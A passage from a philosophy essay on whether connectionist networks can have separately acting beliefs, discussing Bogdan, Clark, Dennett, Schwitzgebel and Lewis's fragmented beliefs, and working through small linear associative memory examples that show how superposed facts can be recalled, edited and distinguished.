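In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan presents the eliminativist with a dilemma. He uses "architecture" to mean the basic components of a mind's representations and the basic programs that handle them. On a weak reading of propositional modularity, people who talk about beliefs are committed only to some architecture that implements them, as paper transactions implement exchanges of money. Bogdan thinks this commitment is too shallow for connectionism to refute. On a strong reading, the architecture itself must be modular, down to the grammatical parts of each stored sentence. Connectionism might refute that, but Bogdan finds no good evidence that common-sense psychology includes it.

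He thinks the eliminativist needs the strong reading because a stored sentence without working parts could not have its effects in virtue of what it means. He says we count a person or an animal as a thinker if it seems to deliberate and choose, even if we don't know how it does so. He adds that much of our own thinking seems loose and disorderly when we observe it. The parts that do come in sentences are products of the mind's machinery, and we can learn little about that machinery from them.

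Bogdan mostly discusses how we report one another's attitudes. We can correctly say that David believes the sand is hot even if David is a small child, or a chimpanzee with no language. We can say that a woman saw the boat or that she saw that the boat was approaching, and nobody supposes that she has one kind of vision for objects and another for facts. He concludes that we cannot infer the structure of inner states from the grammar of our reports.

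These are good reasons not to assume that David's inner states share the grammar of English, but they have little bearing on Clouseau, whose two beliefs could act separately without having any grammar. Bogdan says that his conclusions also cover the more modest reading, on which only whole beliefs are separate units, but there he relies on the claim that a commitment to "some architecture or other" is trivial. That commitment is not trivial if some architectures cannot implement beliefs that act separately, and Ramsey and colleagues say that networks like Network A cannot.

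Bogdan also supposes that when we predict David will not step on the beach, we may just be extrapolating from our own experience. The links we draw between beliefs and actions would then help us keep track of people without matching any particular causal path inside them, which would make the selective-activity test unnecessary. Saying that Clouseau "went by the train" might be a convenient summary of this sort. This account suits prediction better than explanation. Someone who only wants to predict that Clouseau will accuse the butler has no reason to care which belief he uses, but people ask that afterwards, when they want to know how he reached his conclusion.

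### Clark, causal holism and single beliefs as causes

Andy Clark at first wanted to keep the idea that single beliefs are causes but give up propositional modularity. In 1991 he held that a true believer must grasp the relevant concepts and have a conscious mental life. He also seems to have held that it must be possible to say whether a particular belief caused a particular action. Stich, borrowing from Clark, calls this condition the principle of individual efficacy. Once we have established that someone is a believer, asking what she would have done without a given belief, as Clark does, is supposed to meet this condition without our having to find a separate inner state.

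We could revise Clark's question to meet Stich's objection that Clouseau might have fallen back on the hotel belief, but the revised question relies on a difference between having a belief and using it. The revised question is whether Clouseau would have reached his conclusion if he had lacked the train belief and had not used the hotel belief. He would not have, so the train belief now counts as the one that led to his conclusion. But this question makes sense only if Clouseau can have the hotel belief without using it, and Clark's method was supposed to spare us from looking for that difference inside the network.

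Clark argues in *Beyond Eliminativism* that a good higher-level description can group physically different mechanisms, and that belief talk may do so even if it picks out no discrete states of processing. This helps with the common-kind test, since many different networks might count as believing that dogs have fur. But grouping believers this way does not settle Clouseau's case, which concerns what happened in one believer on one occasion.

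Clark later gave up individual efficacy as well, at least in any straightforward sense. Stich (1994) reports in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* that Clark's book *Associative Engines* denies that folk psychology has to treat beliefs and desires as straightforward causes. To exclude cases like the Martian puppet, Clark adds that a believer must be able to judge that she has misapplied a concept, and must sometimes have conscious experiences involving it. Stich doubts that his cat could meet the first condition, and says his family would strongly reject the conclusion that it has no beliefs. Clark's later position also drops the selective-activity test, since Clouseau could meet both conditions whichever belief he used, or even if there were no fact about which one he used.

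Causal holism is the idea that everything a network has stored helps cause everything it does. Gerard O'Brien and Stich exchanged papers in 1991 on whether common-sense psychology can accommodate it. If holism is true, both of Clouseau's beliefs helped produce his conclusion, and so did his belief that cats have fur. That would make every belief a cause, but it would remove the distinction between the reasons someone acted on and everything else he knew.

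A holist could restore the distinction by allowing beliefs to contribute to different degrees. The train belief might have contributed a great deal, the hotel belief very little and the belief about cats almost nothing. The Clouseau example doesn't require an idle belief to contribute exactly zero, so a graded version of the selective-activity test seems fair. We would still need a way to divide up the network's activity and measure each belief's share.

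In a 1995 paper on the commitments of folk psychology, Terence Horgan and John Tienson distinguish two ways a belief can affect thought. It can become active as a representation, or it can affect thought through the network's standing structure without becoming active. They call content that works in the second way morphological. For example, Clouseau may think of the train but never of the fact that people cannot arrive on trains that do not run, even though his inference depends on it.

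This fits ordinary cases well, and it keeps the selective-activity test for beliefs that become active. The test is harder to apply to morphological content. If neither the train nor the hotel comes to Clouseau's mind and he disbelieves the butler's story, we would need a way to tell which part of the standing structure was responsible.

### Beliefs as patterns and dispositions

Daniel Dennett's account of belief requires the least of a believer's inner workings. We take what he calls the intentional stance towards a system when we predict its behaviour by assuming that it is rational, and so mostly believes what is true and wants what is good for it. Dennett counts anything that we can predict reliably and in great detail in this way as a believer, "whatever its innards", in a phrase Stich quotes. On this view, a belief is something like a pattern in what a system does and would do, so no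 network that produced the right behaviour could show that people lack beliefs.

On this view, it becomes unclear how beliefs can be causes. Egan objects that people talk as if they were. In "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health", the word "because" seems to mean the same as it does in "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded". A philosopher who thinks it means something different in the first sentence needs to argue for that.

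Dennett's view can distinguish Clouseau's two possible routes to the same accusation, because the pattern can include more than the accusation. Suppose we tell Clouseau that the train has been running all week. He may hesitate until he remembers the hotel if he reasoned from the train, but he has no reason to hesitate if he reasoned from the hotel. A defender of patterns could say that the two Clouseaus differ only in ways like this, and that if every such difference disappeared there would be nothing left to find out. This keeps a version of the selective-activity test but applies it to dispositions instead of inner states.

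Eric Schwitzgebel has a richer account of the pattern. Someone who believes that there is bourbon in the cabinet is disposed to go there when she wants a Manhattan, and to feel disappointed if she finds only rye. In Schwitzgebel's view, to believe something is to match the stereotype for that belief closely enough in the relevant respects. This allows for in-between cases, such as his example of a driver who gets an e-mail saying that a bridge is closed, sets off towards it anyway, and remembers the e-mail only as he approaches the bridge. Schwitzgebel would say that, on the way, the driver partly believed that the bridge was closed and partly did not.

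Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a representation with that content stored in the right way. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, says that they need to explain which specific representations govern any particular inference or action, which he calls the Problem of Causal Specification. Clouseau might have stored "the train is out of service", "there is no morning train", or "nobody can arrive by rail this week", and it seems doubtful that he reasoned from exactly one of these. The question that Ramsey and colleagues ask about networks is thus also awkward for theories that posit sentences in the head. However, the differences among these three sentences are much finer than the difference between a belief about the train and one about the hotel. It might be clear which of those two beliefs Clouseau used even if there is no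 answer to which sentence about the train he used.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend representationalism by separating storage from access. On their account, the driver had stored the information about the bridge but didn't retrieve it until late. A stored belief can be available to more or fewer mental systems, under more or fewer conditions, so a person can definitely have a belief even when their behaviour is mixed. They also argue that a person who sincerely asserts that the races are equal, but crosses the street to avoid someone of another race, has both an egalitarian and a racist belief, in separate fragments. Her planning and speech draw on the egalitarian belief, while her low-level behaviour draws on the racist one.

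This reply accepts the selective-activity test, and the storage theory explains more directly than a list of dispositions does how a belief can stay inactive. But in the example of the person who crosses the street, the selection is between bodies of belief, so the example doesn't show that the beliefs within a fragment can act one at a time.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also think we can find out by experiment what a person has stored. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets but has to infer that there are fewer than 127 should take longer to agree to the second. That is a reasonable prediction, but a difference in speed would not establish separate storage, because a network with thoroughly superposed weights might also settle faster on answers it had practised more. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that minds store beliefs in the same sense that other computational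 systems store representations. But a trained network is also a computational system, and the 1990 argument put in doubt whether such a network stores its beliefs separately.

### Stich's later doubts

These philosophers disagree about what ordinary people are committed to, and most of them rely on their own intuitions. In 1994 Stich complained that everyone in the debate had done this, himself included. He compared folk psychology with folk physics, whose details surprised the psychologists who studied it. Many people, for example, expect a ball that rolls out of a curved tube to keep curving. Egan is a partial exception because she uses developmental evidence, but that evidence concerns children's concept of belief in general. A more direct test would be to tell people about Clouseau and ask them whether there must be a fact about which belief he used.

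If such studies showed that people do think so, and human memory turned out to have no such facts, common-sense psychology would be wrong about something important. By 1991 Stich doubted that anything would then settle whether "belief" refers to anything, and he argued that the answer would not matter much even if we had it.

Stich thinks that the best theories of reference are those on which a causal chain links a word to what it refers to. But the chain from his use of "Rebecca" to his daughter is quite unlike the chain from "water" to water, and both are unlike the chain from "quark" to quarks. All they have in common is that our intuitions count them as reference. We could define slightly different relations between words and things, and on some of them "believes that *p*" would apply to a great many people. Stich sees no reason to care that the predicate applies to no one on the relation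 our intuitions happen to favour.

This argument may prove too much. We could also define a relation on which "witch" applies to village herbalists, but it would still matter that nobody has the magical powers that made people fear witches. Likewise, it matters which of the supposed features of belief, such as selective activity, human memory actually has.

In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), Stich took these doubts further. He considered the possibility that no rational principle determines whether scientists should drop the entities of a failed theory or keep them under a new description. If so, the personalities and politics of the people involved may determine whether we keep saying that beliefs exist.

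## Small networks in which superposed beliefs can be told apart

Ramsey, Stich and Garon doubted that anyone could tell which stored belief a network had used if the same weights encoded all its beliefs. In the simplest network that stores two facts in the same weights, we can tell which fact it used, and we can do the arithmetic by hand.

### Two facts in the same eight weights

A linear associative memory has input and output units but no hidden units, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with no squeezing function. Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described such memories in 1972. Researchers have recently returned to them as models of how language models recall facts, according to Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*.

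The memory stores pairs of patterns. The first pattern in each pair, the key, goes on the input units and works like a question. The second, the value, should then appear on the output units as the answer. To store a pair, we multiply each number in the value by each number in the key and add the product to the weight between those two units. In symbols, the full table of weights is

W = Σ_i v_i k_i^T,

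where k_i is the key of fact *i*, v_i is its value, and v_i k_i^T is the table of their products.

Suppose Clouseau's memory has four inputs and two outputs, and therefore eight weights. The key for the train is k_1 = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, and its value, v_1 = (2, 1), is the code for "out of service". The key for the village hotel is k_2 = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, and its value, v_2 = (1, 3), is the code for "closed for the season".

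| | Weights to the first output | Weights to the second output |
|---|---|---|
| Train fact | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Hotel fact | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −1.5, 1.5, −1.5 |
| Both facts (W) | 1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 2, −1, 2, −1 |

Both facts contribute to every weight, so they are completely superposed. With the train key on the inputs, the first output is (1.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 2 and the second is (2 − 1 + 2 − 1)/2 = 1. The pair (2, 1) is the code for "out of service". With the hotel key, the outputs are (1.5 − 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 1 and (2 + 1 + 2 + 1)/2 = 3, and (1, 3) is the code for "closed for the season".

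We can make Clouseau forget about the train by subtracting the first row of the table from the last. This changes all eight weights and leaves the values in the second row. The hotel key still gives exactly (1, 3), but the train key now gives (0, 0). Clouseau has lost one belief and kept the other, so his memory passes the single-change test even though no weight stores only one belief.

The subtraction works because the two keys are orthogonal, meaning their overlap is zero. The overlap is the total we get by multiplying the keys number by number and adding the products. Since beliefs stored in the same weights can be separated this way, widespread weight changes, like those Ramsey and colleagues found between Networks A and B, are poor evidence that beliefs are inseparable.

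If Clouseau hears that the train is running again, we can revise his belief by multiplying the difference between the new value and the old one by the key, and adding the result to the weights. We use the difference because if we stored the new value itself under the same key, the memory would return the sum of the old and new values. Researchers later changed single facts in language models with edits of this general form, called rank-one edits.

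### Two routes to the same conclusion

The same memory can model Clouseau's choice between his two reasons. We add a unit that sums the two outputs, and a total above 2 represents the conclusion that the butler is lying. The train fact gives a total of 3 and the hotel fact gives 4, so either fact is enough for that conclusion.

Suppose Clouseau thinks of the train, which puts the train key on the inputs. The output is the sum of the stored facts' values, each multiplied by the overlap between that fact's key and the input. The train fact contributes (2, 1) and the hotel fact contributes (0, 0). Clouseau has therefore reasoned from the train fact alone, even though the same weights also store the hotel fact. *TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud et al., 2026), a paper on an editable memory for language models, uses the same additive breakdown to trace an output to the stored facts behind it.

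Stich objected to Clark's method because Clouseau might have fallen back on the hotel belief. That possibility isn't a problem here, because we can calculate what each belief contributed on the actual occasion.

Stich says that the belief Clouseau used was the more salient one, and salience can come in degrees. If the input is 0.9 times the train key plus 0.1 times the hotel key, the total is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1. The train fact supplies 2.7 of this, or about 87%, which is the kind of measure a causal holist needs.

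When Clouseau thinks only of the train, the hotel fact doesn't seem to be why he concludes that the butler was lying. Its share of the weights adds 0.25 to the first output through each of two connections and subtracts 0.25 through each of the other two. It could be said that the hotel fact is therefore not really idle, since effects that cancel are still effects. But nothing else in the network responds to these amounts before they cancel, so every later step is the same as it would be if he had never heard about the hotel.

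A more serious difficulty is that the weights alone do not determine which facts are in the memory. The same eight weights would result from storing (3, 4)/√2 under the key (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −2)/√2 under the key (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2. These keys are also orthogonal, so they separate the two stored patterns just as cleanly. We can tell that Clouseau's memory holds facts about the train and the hotel only if we know which patterns the rest of his mind uses to ask about them. Separate beliefs in this memory therefore depend on both the weights and the code for the questions.

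### Keys that overlap

Clouseau now learns a third fact, that the station hotel is fully booked. Its key is k_3 = (1, 1, 1, −1)/2, and the code for "fully booked" is v_3 = (4, 0). The key overlaps each of the other two by 0.5, which is reasonable because a station hotel has something in common with both trains and hotels. We store the fact as before, by adding v_3 k_3^T to the weights.

| Question | Correct value | Recall before the third fact | Recall after it |
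|---|---|---|---|
| Train | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Village hotel | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Station hotel | (4, 0) | (1.5, 2) | (5.5, 2) |

All three answers are now wrong to some extent. If Clouseau reads each output as the nearest stored value, he still gets both hotels right. But (4, 1) is closer to the code for "fully booked" than to "out of service", so he now thinks the train is fully booked. His memory fails the single-change test because learning the new fact made him lose an old one.

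The difference comes from the keys, which now overlap, since superposition was already complete before the third fact. Without any overlap, the memory would have no crosstalk, but it would not generalize either. The third column shows this generalization. Before Clouseau had heard anything about the station hotel, its key gave a blend of what he knew about the train and the village hotel. Abdulla and colleagues point out that a memory can answer a reworded question for the same reason, because the new wording produces a key similar to the old one.

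The failure can be repaired by changing the weights to the first output. After the third fact, these are 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and −1.5. If we change them to 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and −3.5, the train key again gives (2, 1), and the answers for both hotels stay the same. The change is −2 times the pattern (0.5, 0, 0.5, 1), which has an overlap of 1 with the train key and 0 with each of the other keys. Such a pattern exists for any key that is not a weighted sum of the other keys. So when keys overlap but none is a weighted sum of the rest, a more careful storage method passes the test that the simplest method fails.

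If a key is a weighted sum of other keys, no method can make its answer independent of theirs. For example, the train key and the village hotel key add up to (1, 0, 1, 0). Whatever the network's weights are, this input gives the sum of the answers for the train and the village hotel, so Clouseau can't learn a different answer to it without changing what he recalls about at least one of them. With only four inputs, any set of five keys includes at least one that is a weighted sum of the others, so a linear memory with more facts than inputs can't make all of its exact answers independent.

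### How crosstalk grows

If all keys have length 1, the memory's answer to key *i* is

W k_i = v_i + Σ_{j≠i} (k_j · k_i) v_j,

where k_j · k_i is the overlap of the two keys. The first term is the right answer and the rest is crosstalk. If the values also have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another, the squared length of the crosstalk is simply the sum of the squared overlaps. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) derives from this how closely the recalled pattern points in the direction of the right one. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 divided by the square root of (1 + the sum of the squared overlaps).

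For random keys with *d* numbers each, a squared overlap averages 1/*d*, because a key's squared overlaps with *d* perpendicular directions add up to 1 and, for a random key, are equal on average. With *n* facts in memory, the squared crosstalk therefore averages (*n* − 1)/*d*. If *d* is 1,000 and there are 101 facts, the error is about a third as long as the right answer, and the cosine is about 0.95. With 1,001 facts, the error is about as long as the right answer, and the cosine falls to about 0.71.

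In his 1994 review of Clark's book, Stich asked whether a network represents something to a greater degree as its training goes on. He thought that if it does, networks would differ from an inner language, where a sentence is either present or absent. Recall in a linear memory comes in degrees, but adding a step that picks the best-matching answer can make recall either right or wrong.

That further step also greatly affects how many facts fit. Barnfield and colleagues study a memory with *d* inputs and *d* outputs, random keys and random values. They score every candidate answer by how well it matches the output, and count a fact as recalled if the right answer scores highest. The right answer scores about 1. The crosstalk is spread over *d* directions, so a typical wrong answer scores about √*n*/*d* above or below zero. The highest score among *n* wrong answers is about √(2*n* log *n*)/*d*,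 which reaches 1 when *d*² = 2*n* log *n*.

They prove that this rough calculation gives the true limit for very large memories. Some choice of weights almost certainly recalls every fact if *d*² is above that value by any fixed percentage, and almost certainly no choice does if *d*² is below it by any fixed percentage. For *d* = 1,000, the formula gives about 46,000 facts. They also prove that adding up the products of keys and values, as we did for Clouseau, is enough if *d*² is more than 8*n* log *n*, which allows about 13,000 facts for the same *d*.

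If a memory of this size stores 5,000 facts, it has five times as many facts as inputs, so the exact outputs cannot all be independent. Yet the best wrong answer to a typical question scores only about 0.3. Subtracting one fact shifts the scores of most answers to other questions by about 0.001, and the deleted answer's score on those questions by about 0.03. Nearly every other question keeps the same top-scoring answer. If Henry's memory worked like this, he could forget one fact and keep the rest, as common sense describes, although every output would have changed slightly. Closer to the memory's limit, the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong answer's score narrows, and a small shift could change an answer.

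The keys in real memories are unlikely to be random, because related facts tend to have related keys. Abdulla and colleagues therefore derive limits from the actual overlaps. They show that *n* can be at most *d*(1 + ε²) for any choice of keys, where ε² is the average squared crosstalk. With *d* = 1,000 and ε² = 0.1, the best possible keys allow 1,100 facts, compared with about 100 for random keys.

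They also prove that if the overlaps between a fact's key and the other keys are small enough to guarantee correct recall, deleting another fact preserves that guarantee, because it removes a source of error. In the memory with three facts, deleting the one about the train moves the answer for the station hotel from (5.5, 2) to (4.5, 1.5), which is closer to the correct (4, 0). Without the guarantee, deleting a fact could make recall worse, since two errors might have been cancelling each other out.

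### What hidden units change

All of this depends on contributions adding up, as they do in a linear network. They usually don't add up in a network with hidden units. For example, a hidden unit might output its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If one stored fact contributes 2 to the total and another contributes −1, the output is 1. Removing the first fact lowers the output from 1 to 0, so it seems to have contributed 1. But if the second fact had not been there, removing the first would have lowered the output from 2 to 0. The first fact's contribution to the output therefore depends on what else is in the memory, and there is no single correct way to divide the output between the two facts.

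Items can affect one another's contributions to the output even when they are stored separately. In a modern Hopfield network, each key and value can have its own slot, with no superposition. The network compares the input with every key, turns the matches into shares that add up to 1, and blends the values in those proportions. Suppose the shares are 80%, 10% and 10%. If we delete one of the weaker items, the other two shares rise to about 89% and 11%. Abdulla and colleagues note that deleting one item changes the contribution of every other, whereas in a linear memory it changes none. Contributions can therefore be independent even when the items are completely superposed.

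In practice, the dependence may not matter much. Abdulla and colleagues tested a Hopfield-type memory on questions that require several facts in sequence. When outdated facts stayed in the store next to their replacements, 24% of the answers involved contradictions, compared with none when the outdated facts were gone.

Hidden and output units with a cut-off can also remove crosstalk. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in very small networks. One kind of network had to encode several features in a smaller number of hidden units and then reconstruct them. Without a cut-off, the networks kept only as many features as they had hidden units. When the output units had a cut-off and the features seldom occurred together, the networks learned to superpose more features than they had hidden units. For example, they could place five features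 in two dimensions, pointing towards the corners of a regular pentagon.

In the pentagon, when one feature is present, its own output unit gets a total of 1, the units for the two neighbouring features get 0.31 each, and the units for the other two get −0.81 each. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours down to 0, and the cut-off sets the negative totals to 0. Only the correct feature is left, at 0.69, and slightly larger weights can restore it to 1.

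This fails when certain features occur together, so superposed items that are easy to tell apart one at a time can be impossible to use together. If two features that are not neighbours are both present, each pushes the other's total down to 0.19, and the bias takes both below zero. The feature between them gets 0.31 from each and stays above zero after the bias. The network then outputs only that feature, which was not present.

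Elhage and colleagues studied features in activations, which are closer to occurrent beliefs than to standing ones. A feature such as "there is a dog" also need not be a belief. But ordinary training produced arrangements with limited crosstalk in their networks, whereas we chose Clouseau's keys by hand.

### Forster and Saidel's counterexample

Philosophers had argued about whether superposed beliefs can act separately long before this work. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, took the 1990 argument to depend on the idea that if the units and connections that encode one representation are causally active, then so is every other representation they encode. In their abstract, they offer a model as a clear and concrete counterexample. They conclude that common-sense psychology and connectionism are complementary theories with different limitations,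 and that the two will develop together where they overlap.

Ramsey replied in the same year that the model needs features that are both causally discrete and truly distributed, but that it has none.

It's easy to build a network that deserves this criticism. We could give Clouseau one hidden unit that responds only to questions about the train and another that responds only to questions about the hotel. One could be on while the other was off, so the beliefs would act separately. But they would also be stored in separate places, and Ramsey and colleagues never denied that such networks are possible. A defender of belief needs a single state that is both spread across many units and active separately from other beliefs.

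The fact about the train in Clouseau's linear memory seems to qualify. It is spread over all eight weights and shares them all with the fact about the hotel, yet it can determine an answer to which the hotel fact contributes nothing. So the idea that Forster and Saidel attributed to the 1990 argument is false as a general claim about networks.

Ramsey could reply that this fact is not really a part of the memory, because the first weight is 1.5 and nothing in it separates the 1 that came from the train from the 0.5 that came from the hotel. Nothing in the height of the water separates two crossing waves either, but we still count two. Each key brings out the effect of one fact without the other. I would call that discrete in the sense that matters for belief, although someone who requires a physical boundary will disagree.

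We can conclude less about Network A from the linear memory. The memory has no hidden units, and no network could learn the sixteen sentences without them. We also made its keys orthogonal, whereas Network A used whatever codes and hidden patterns it ended up with. The 1990 paper conceded that Network A might contain a covert separate encoding. The linear memory makes this more believable, but only an analysis of Network A itself could confirm it.

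### Haybron on distribution and superposition

In 2000, Daniel Haybron defended explaining what a network does by citing particular items of information in it. He argued that any problem with such explanations comes from superposition, not from distribution, which critics had blamed.

This fits van Gelder's distinction between the two senses of "distributed". If the train fact and the hotel fact each had its own eight weights, we could easily tell which fact the network had used.

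Haybron, building on Clark's account, also sketched a theory of causation for networks on which explanations that cite stored information survive superposition, and he argued that such explanations are informative. If his theory keeps Clark's original test of what would have happened without the belief, it has to deal with the case in which Clouseau falls back on the hotel. Measuring each fact's contribution avoids that problem in a linear network, but, as we saw, the contributions may have no unique measure in a network with hidden units. A full defence would need a way to measure them in such networks, or a reason to think that the interactions are usually too small to matter.

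### Smolensky's case for belief

Paul Smolensky defended belief in a 1995 chapter called *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology: A Case for Belief*. His subject was the common-kind test: whether "believes that dogs have fur" can be a projectable predicate if the networks that believe it have very different weights.

The linear memory illustrates how this might be so. Many different memories with four inputs and two outputs can use Clouseau's codes and correctly recall the fact about the train. Their weights can differ everywhere, because they may hold any number of other facts. But they all satisfy the equation W k_1 = v_1, so we can generalize about them in ways we could not about a list of unrelated cases joined by "or". Each will keep the fact when we add another fact whose key is orthogonal to k_1. Each will output half of v_1 when given the train key at half strength.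 Averaging the weights of any two gives a memory that also recalls the fact.

The common-kind test requires only a shared feature that supports generalizations, and a disposition can be one. The equation can therefore describe such a feature even if it merely restates how these memories are disposed to answer. Ramsey and colleagues did reject dispositions as a substitute for beliefs, but their reason was that dispositions do not seem to act selectively.

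Hidden units make the generalizations harder to find. If we swap two hidden units together with all their connections, the network answers every question as before, but the average of the original and swapped networks may give different answers. Two memories that use different keys for the train would also satisfy different equations, so we would need to translate between their codes before we could say what they share.

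Stich and Ted Warfield replied to Smolensky in the same volume with a chapter called *Do Connectionist Minds Have Beliefs?* Stich cites this reply in his review of Clark, where he doubts that the existence of beliefs depends on what ordinary people think about them. If that doubt is justified, Smolensky could be right about projectable predicates without having shown that beliefs exist, and showing that the predicates are not projectable would not be enough to establish eliminativism.

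In his 1994 reply to Forster and Saidel, Ramsey made some concessions on the common-kind test. He was more inclined to agree with them about projectability than about separate causes, and he offered a revised account of what he, Stich and Garon should have said.

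## Lewis's map of Princeton: what theories of fragmented belief require

The philosopher David Lewis used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs could not all be true. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis explains that by "roughly" he means to within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the street and the railway would differ in direction by at least 50 degrees, but the third allows at most 20.

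In classical logic, inconsistent premises imply everything, but Lewis did not believe everything, or even the conjunction of these three claims. He says his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments that were active in different situations. One fragment contained the belief about the street, another contained the belief about the railway, and both contained the belief that the street and the railway were parallel. Once he put the fragments together, he concluded that both run roughly northeast–southwest.

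### Fragments as bodies of belief

According to Lewis, a person believes whatever follows from any one fragment. The fragment about the street implied that the railway was within 40 degrees of east–west, so Lewis believed that, even though he also believed that the railway ran north–south. But he did not believe that the street and the railway met at something like a right angle, because no single fragment contained both of the beliefs that together implied it. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo 2019) quotes a similar rule from Robert Stalnaker's 1984 book *Inquiry*, on which someone believes a proposition if at least one of her belief states entails it.

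A network has fragments of this kind if it meets three conditions:

1. It combines information within a fragment, so that it can draw conclusions that need several items from the same fragment.
2. It does not combine information across fragments, so that it fails to draw conclusions that need an item from each.
3. Cues in the situation settle which fragment is in play.

Lewis does not say which situations brought out which fragment. Elga and Rayo tell a similar story about a man who treats Charing Cross Road as running east–west when he walks to Leicester Square, and as running north–south when he goes there by train. Suppose that which fragment Lewis used also depended on whether he was walking or taking the train.

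A very small network could then model him. One input is on when he is on foot, and another is on when he is on a train. Both connect to a single hidden unit, with weights of 1 and 2 respectively. The hidden unit connects to one output for the street and one for the railway, each with a weight of 1. The hidden and output units have no biases, and each outputs the sum of its weighted inputs. The network codes east–west as 1, north–south as 2, and northeast–southwest as 1.5.

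| Cue | Hidden unit | Nassau Street | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 1 | 1 (east–west) | 1 (east–west) |
| By train | 2 | 2 (north–south) | 2 (north–south) |

The equal output weights encode the belief that the street and the railway are parallel, and the network uses them under both cues. When Lewis is on foot, this belief and the direction for that cue together yield the conclusion that the railway runs east–west. Neither cue alone yields the conclusion that the two meet at a right angle. We can also revise one fragment alone. If we change the first weight from 1 to 1.5, Lewis thinks on foot that both run northeast–southwest, but on the train he still thinks that both run north–south. If we also change the second weight to 1.5, he is right under both cues.

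Lewis and Stalnaker need separable bodies of information like these, but not separable beliefs within them. Lewis is inclined to think that a fragment includes everything that classically follows from it, which is infinitely many beliefs, too many for any memory to store one by one. A fragment could even be a single sketch map, since Lewis says only that something about how the beliefs are stored or used keeps them from all appearing at once.

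Stalnaker's approach treats a belief state as a set of possibilities, here the layouts of the town that the state leaves open. If we treat the directions as exact, someone who thinks that the street runs east–west and that the railway is parallel to it leaves open the same layouts as someone who thinks that both run east–west. They are therefore in the same belief state. We listed its contents in two ways, and the state does not determine which list gives the "real" separate beliefs.

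Lewis's general account of the mind also allows for beliefs that act only together. In *Reduction of Mind*, he says that folk psychology describes how mental states cause behaviour "singly or in combination".

### Access tables

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe a divided mind by listing what information is available in which situation. They compare an ordinary phone book with a reverse phone book, which sorts the same entries by number. Computer hackers in the early 1980s valued reverse phone books because they could quickly look up the name for a number. Human memory has similar limits. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she lives in apartment 23-H. But if someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't come up with her name.

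Each row of an access table gives a kind of choice situation and the information that the person can use immediately in it. The table above, without the column for the hidden unit, is an access table for Lewis.

Such a table is more informative than a list of contradictory beliefs. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a man with no beard. A second witness picks beardless men and helps draw a bearded one. We could say that both witnesses believe the culprit had a beard and also believe he didn't, but only with the table can we predict what each will do in a line-up or with the artist.

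Access tables imply almost nothing about how information is stored. Elga and Rayo say that the rows need not correspond to parts of the mind, and that a person need not have stored the available information explicitly in advance. They borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh, in which a customer who wants a book quickly may not care whether it comes from a warehouse or is printed on demand.

The example of Lewis shows how much the table leaves open. Imagine a second memory that is simply a list of four entries, one for each combination of cue and question. It has the same access table as the network, but we can change any of its entries and leave the other three alone. The network does not allow this. Each of its answers is the weight from the cue multiplied by the weight to the output, so whatever the weights are,

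(street on foot) × (railway by train) = (railway on foot) × (street by train).

Both sides are the product of the same four weights. Changing only the on-foot answer about the street to northeast–southwest would require 1.5 × 2 to equal 1 × 2, which is false. So the list passes the single-change test for these four answers and the network fails it, but an access table cannot distinguish the two.

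Elga and Rayo reject the suggestion that Jack has no relevant state before anyone asks him a question, because something about him must explain why he then answers so quickly. A network described by such a table therefore needs some lasting state that explains its pattern of access, though the state can take any form. The three conditions apply mainly to what the network does. In each kind of situation, it should act on all the information in the table's row for that situation together, and information missing from the row should not affect its choices there. The situations are the cues, and they must be broad enough for the table to describe behaviour systematically, because a table with a new row for every occasion would just record what happened.

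The theory demands even less if we take the table to be only a useful model. Elga and Rayo allow for this reading, as well as for one on which there is a fact about which table is correct. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, replace the information in each row with a credence function, which gives the person's degree of confidence in each proposition. Andy Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, also presents fragmentation as a programme for modelling people who can use information for some purposes and not others. (He is not the Frances Egan who replied to the 1990 argument.)

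Elga and Rayo also deny that a row is a belief, or that having information in some row is enough to believe it. They would ascribe a belief only if the whole table predicts enough of the behaviour we expect from someone who has it. Stalnaker's rule implies that Lewis definitely believed that Nassau Street ran east–west, whereas on Elga and Rayo's view he may have been too divided for a simple yes or no answer to whether he believed it.

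### Fragments as data structures

Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, want a theory of memory itself. They define fragments as distinct data structures that a mind can access independently. Each has a heading, usually the place where the person acquired the information. Someone who learns a new word in a café called Bar Bert stores it under that heading and recalls it more easily when reminded of the café. If no heading fits the current situation, the mind searches a recently used fragment or the largest one.

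On this theory, Lewis might have had one fragment for the town centre and one for the station, each with its own copy of the belief that the street and the railway are parallel. Bendaña and Mandelbaum call this redundancy. They think it makes some beliefs hard to change, because evidence that removes one copy may leave the others in place. A mind automatically repairs a contradiction within a fragment, but a contradiction between fragments can last until something activates both. The two fragments then merge, and the mind deletes, deactivates or moves the weaker belief.

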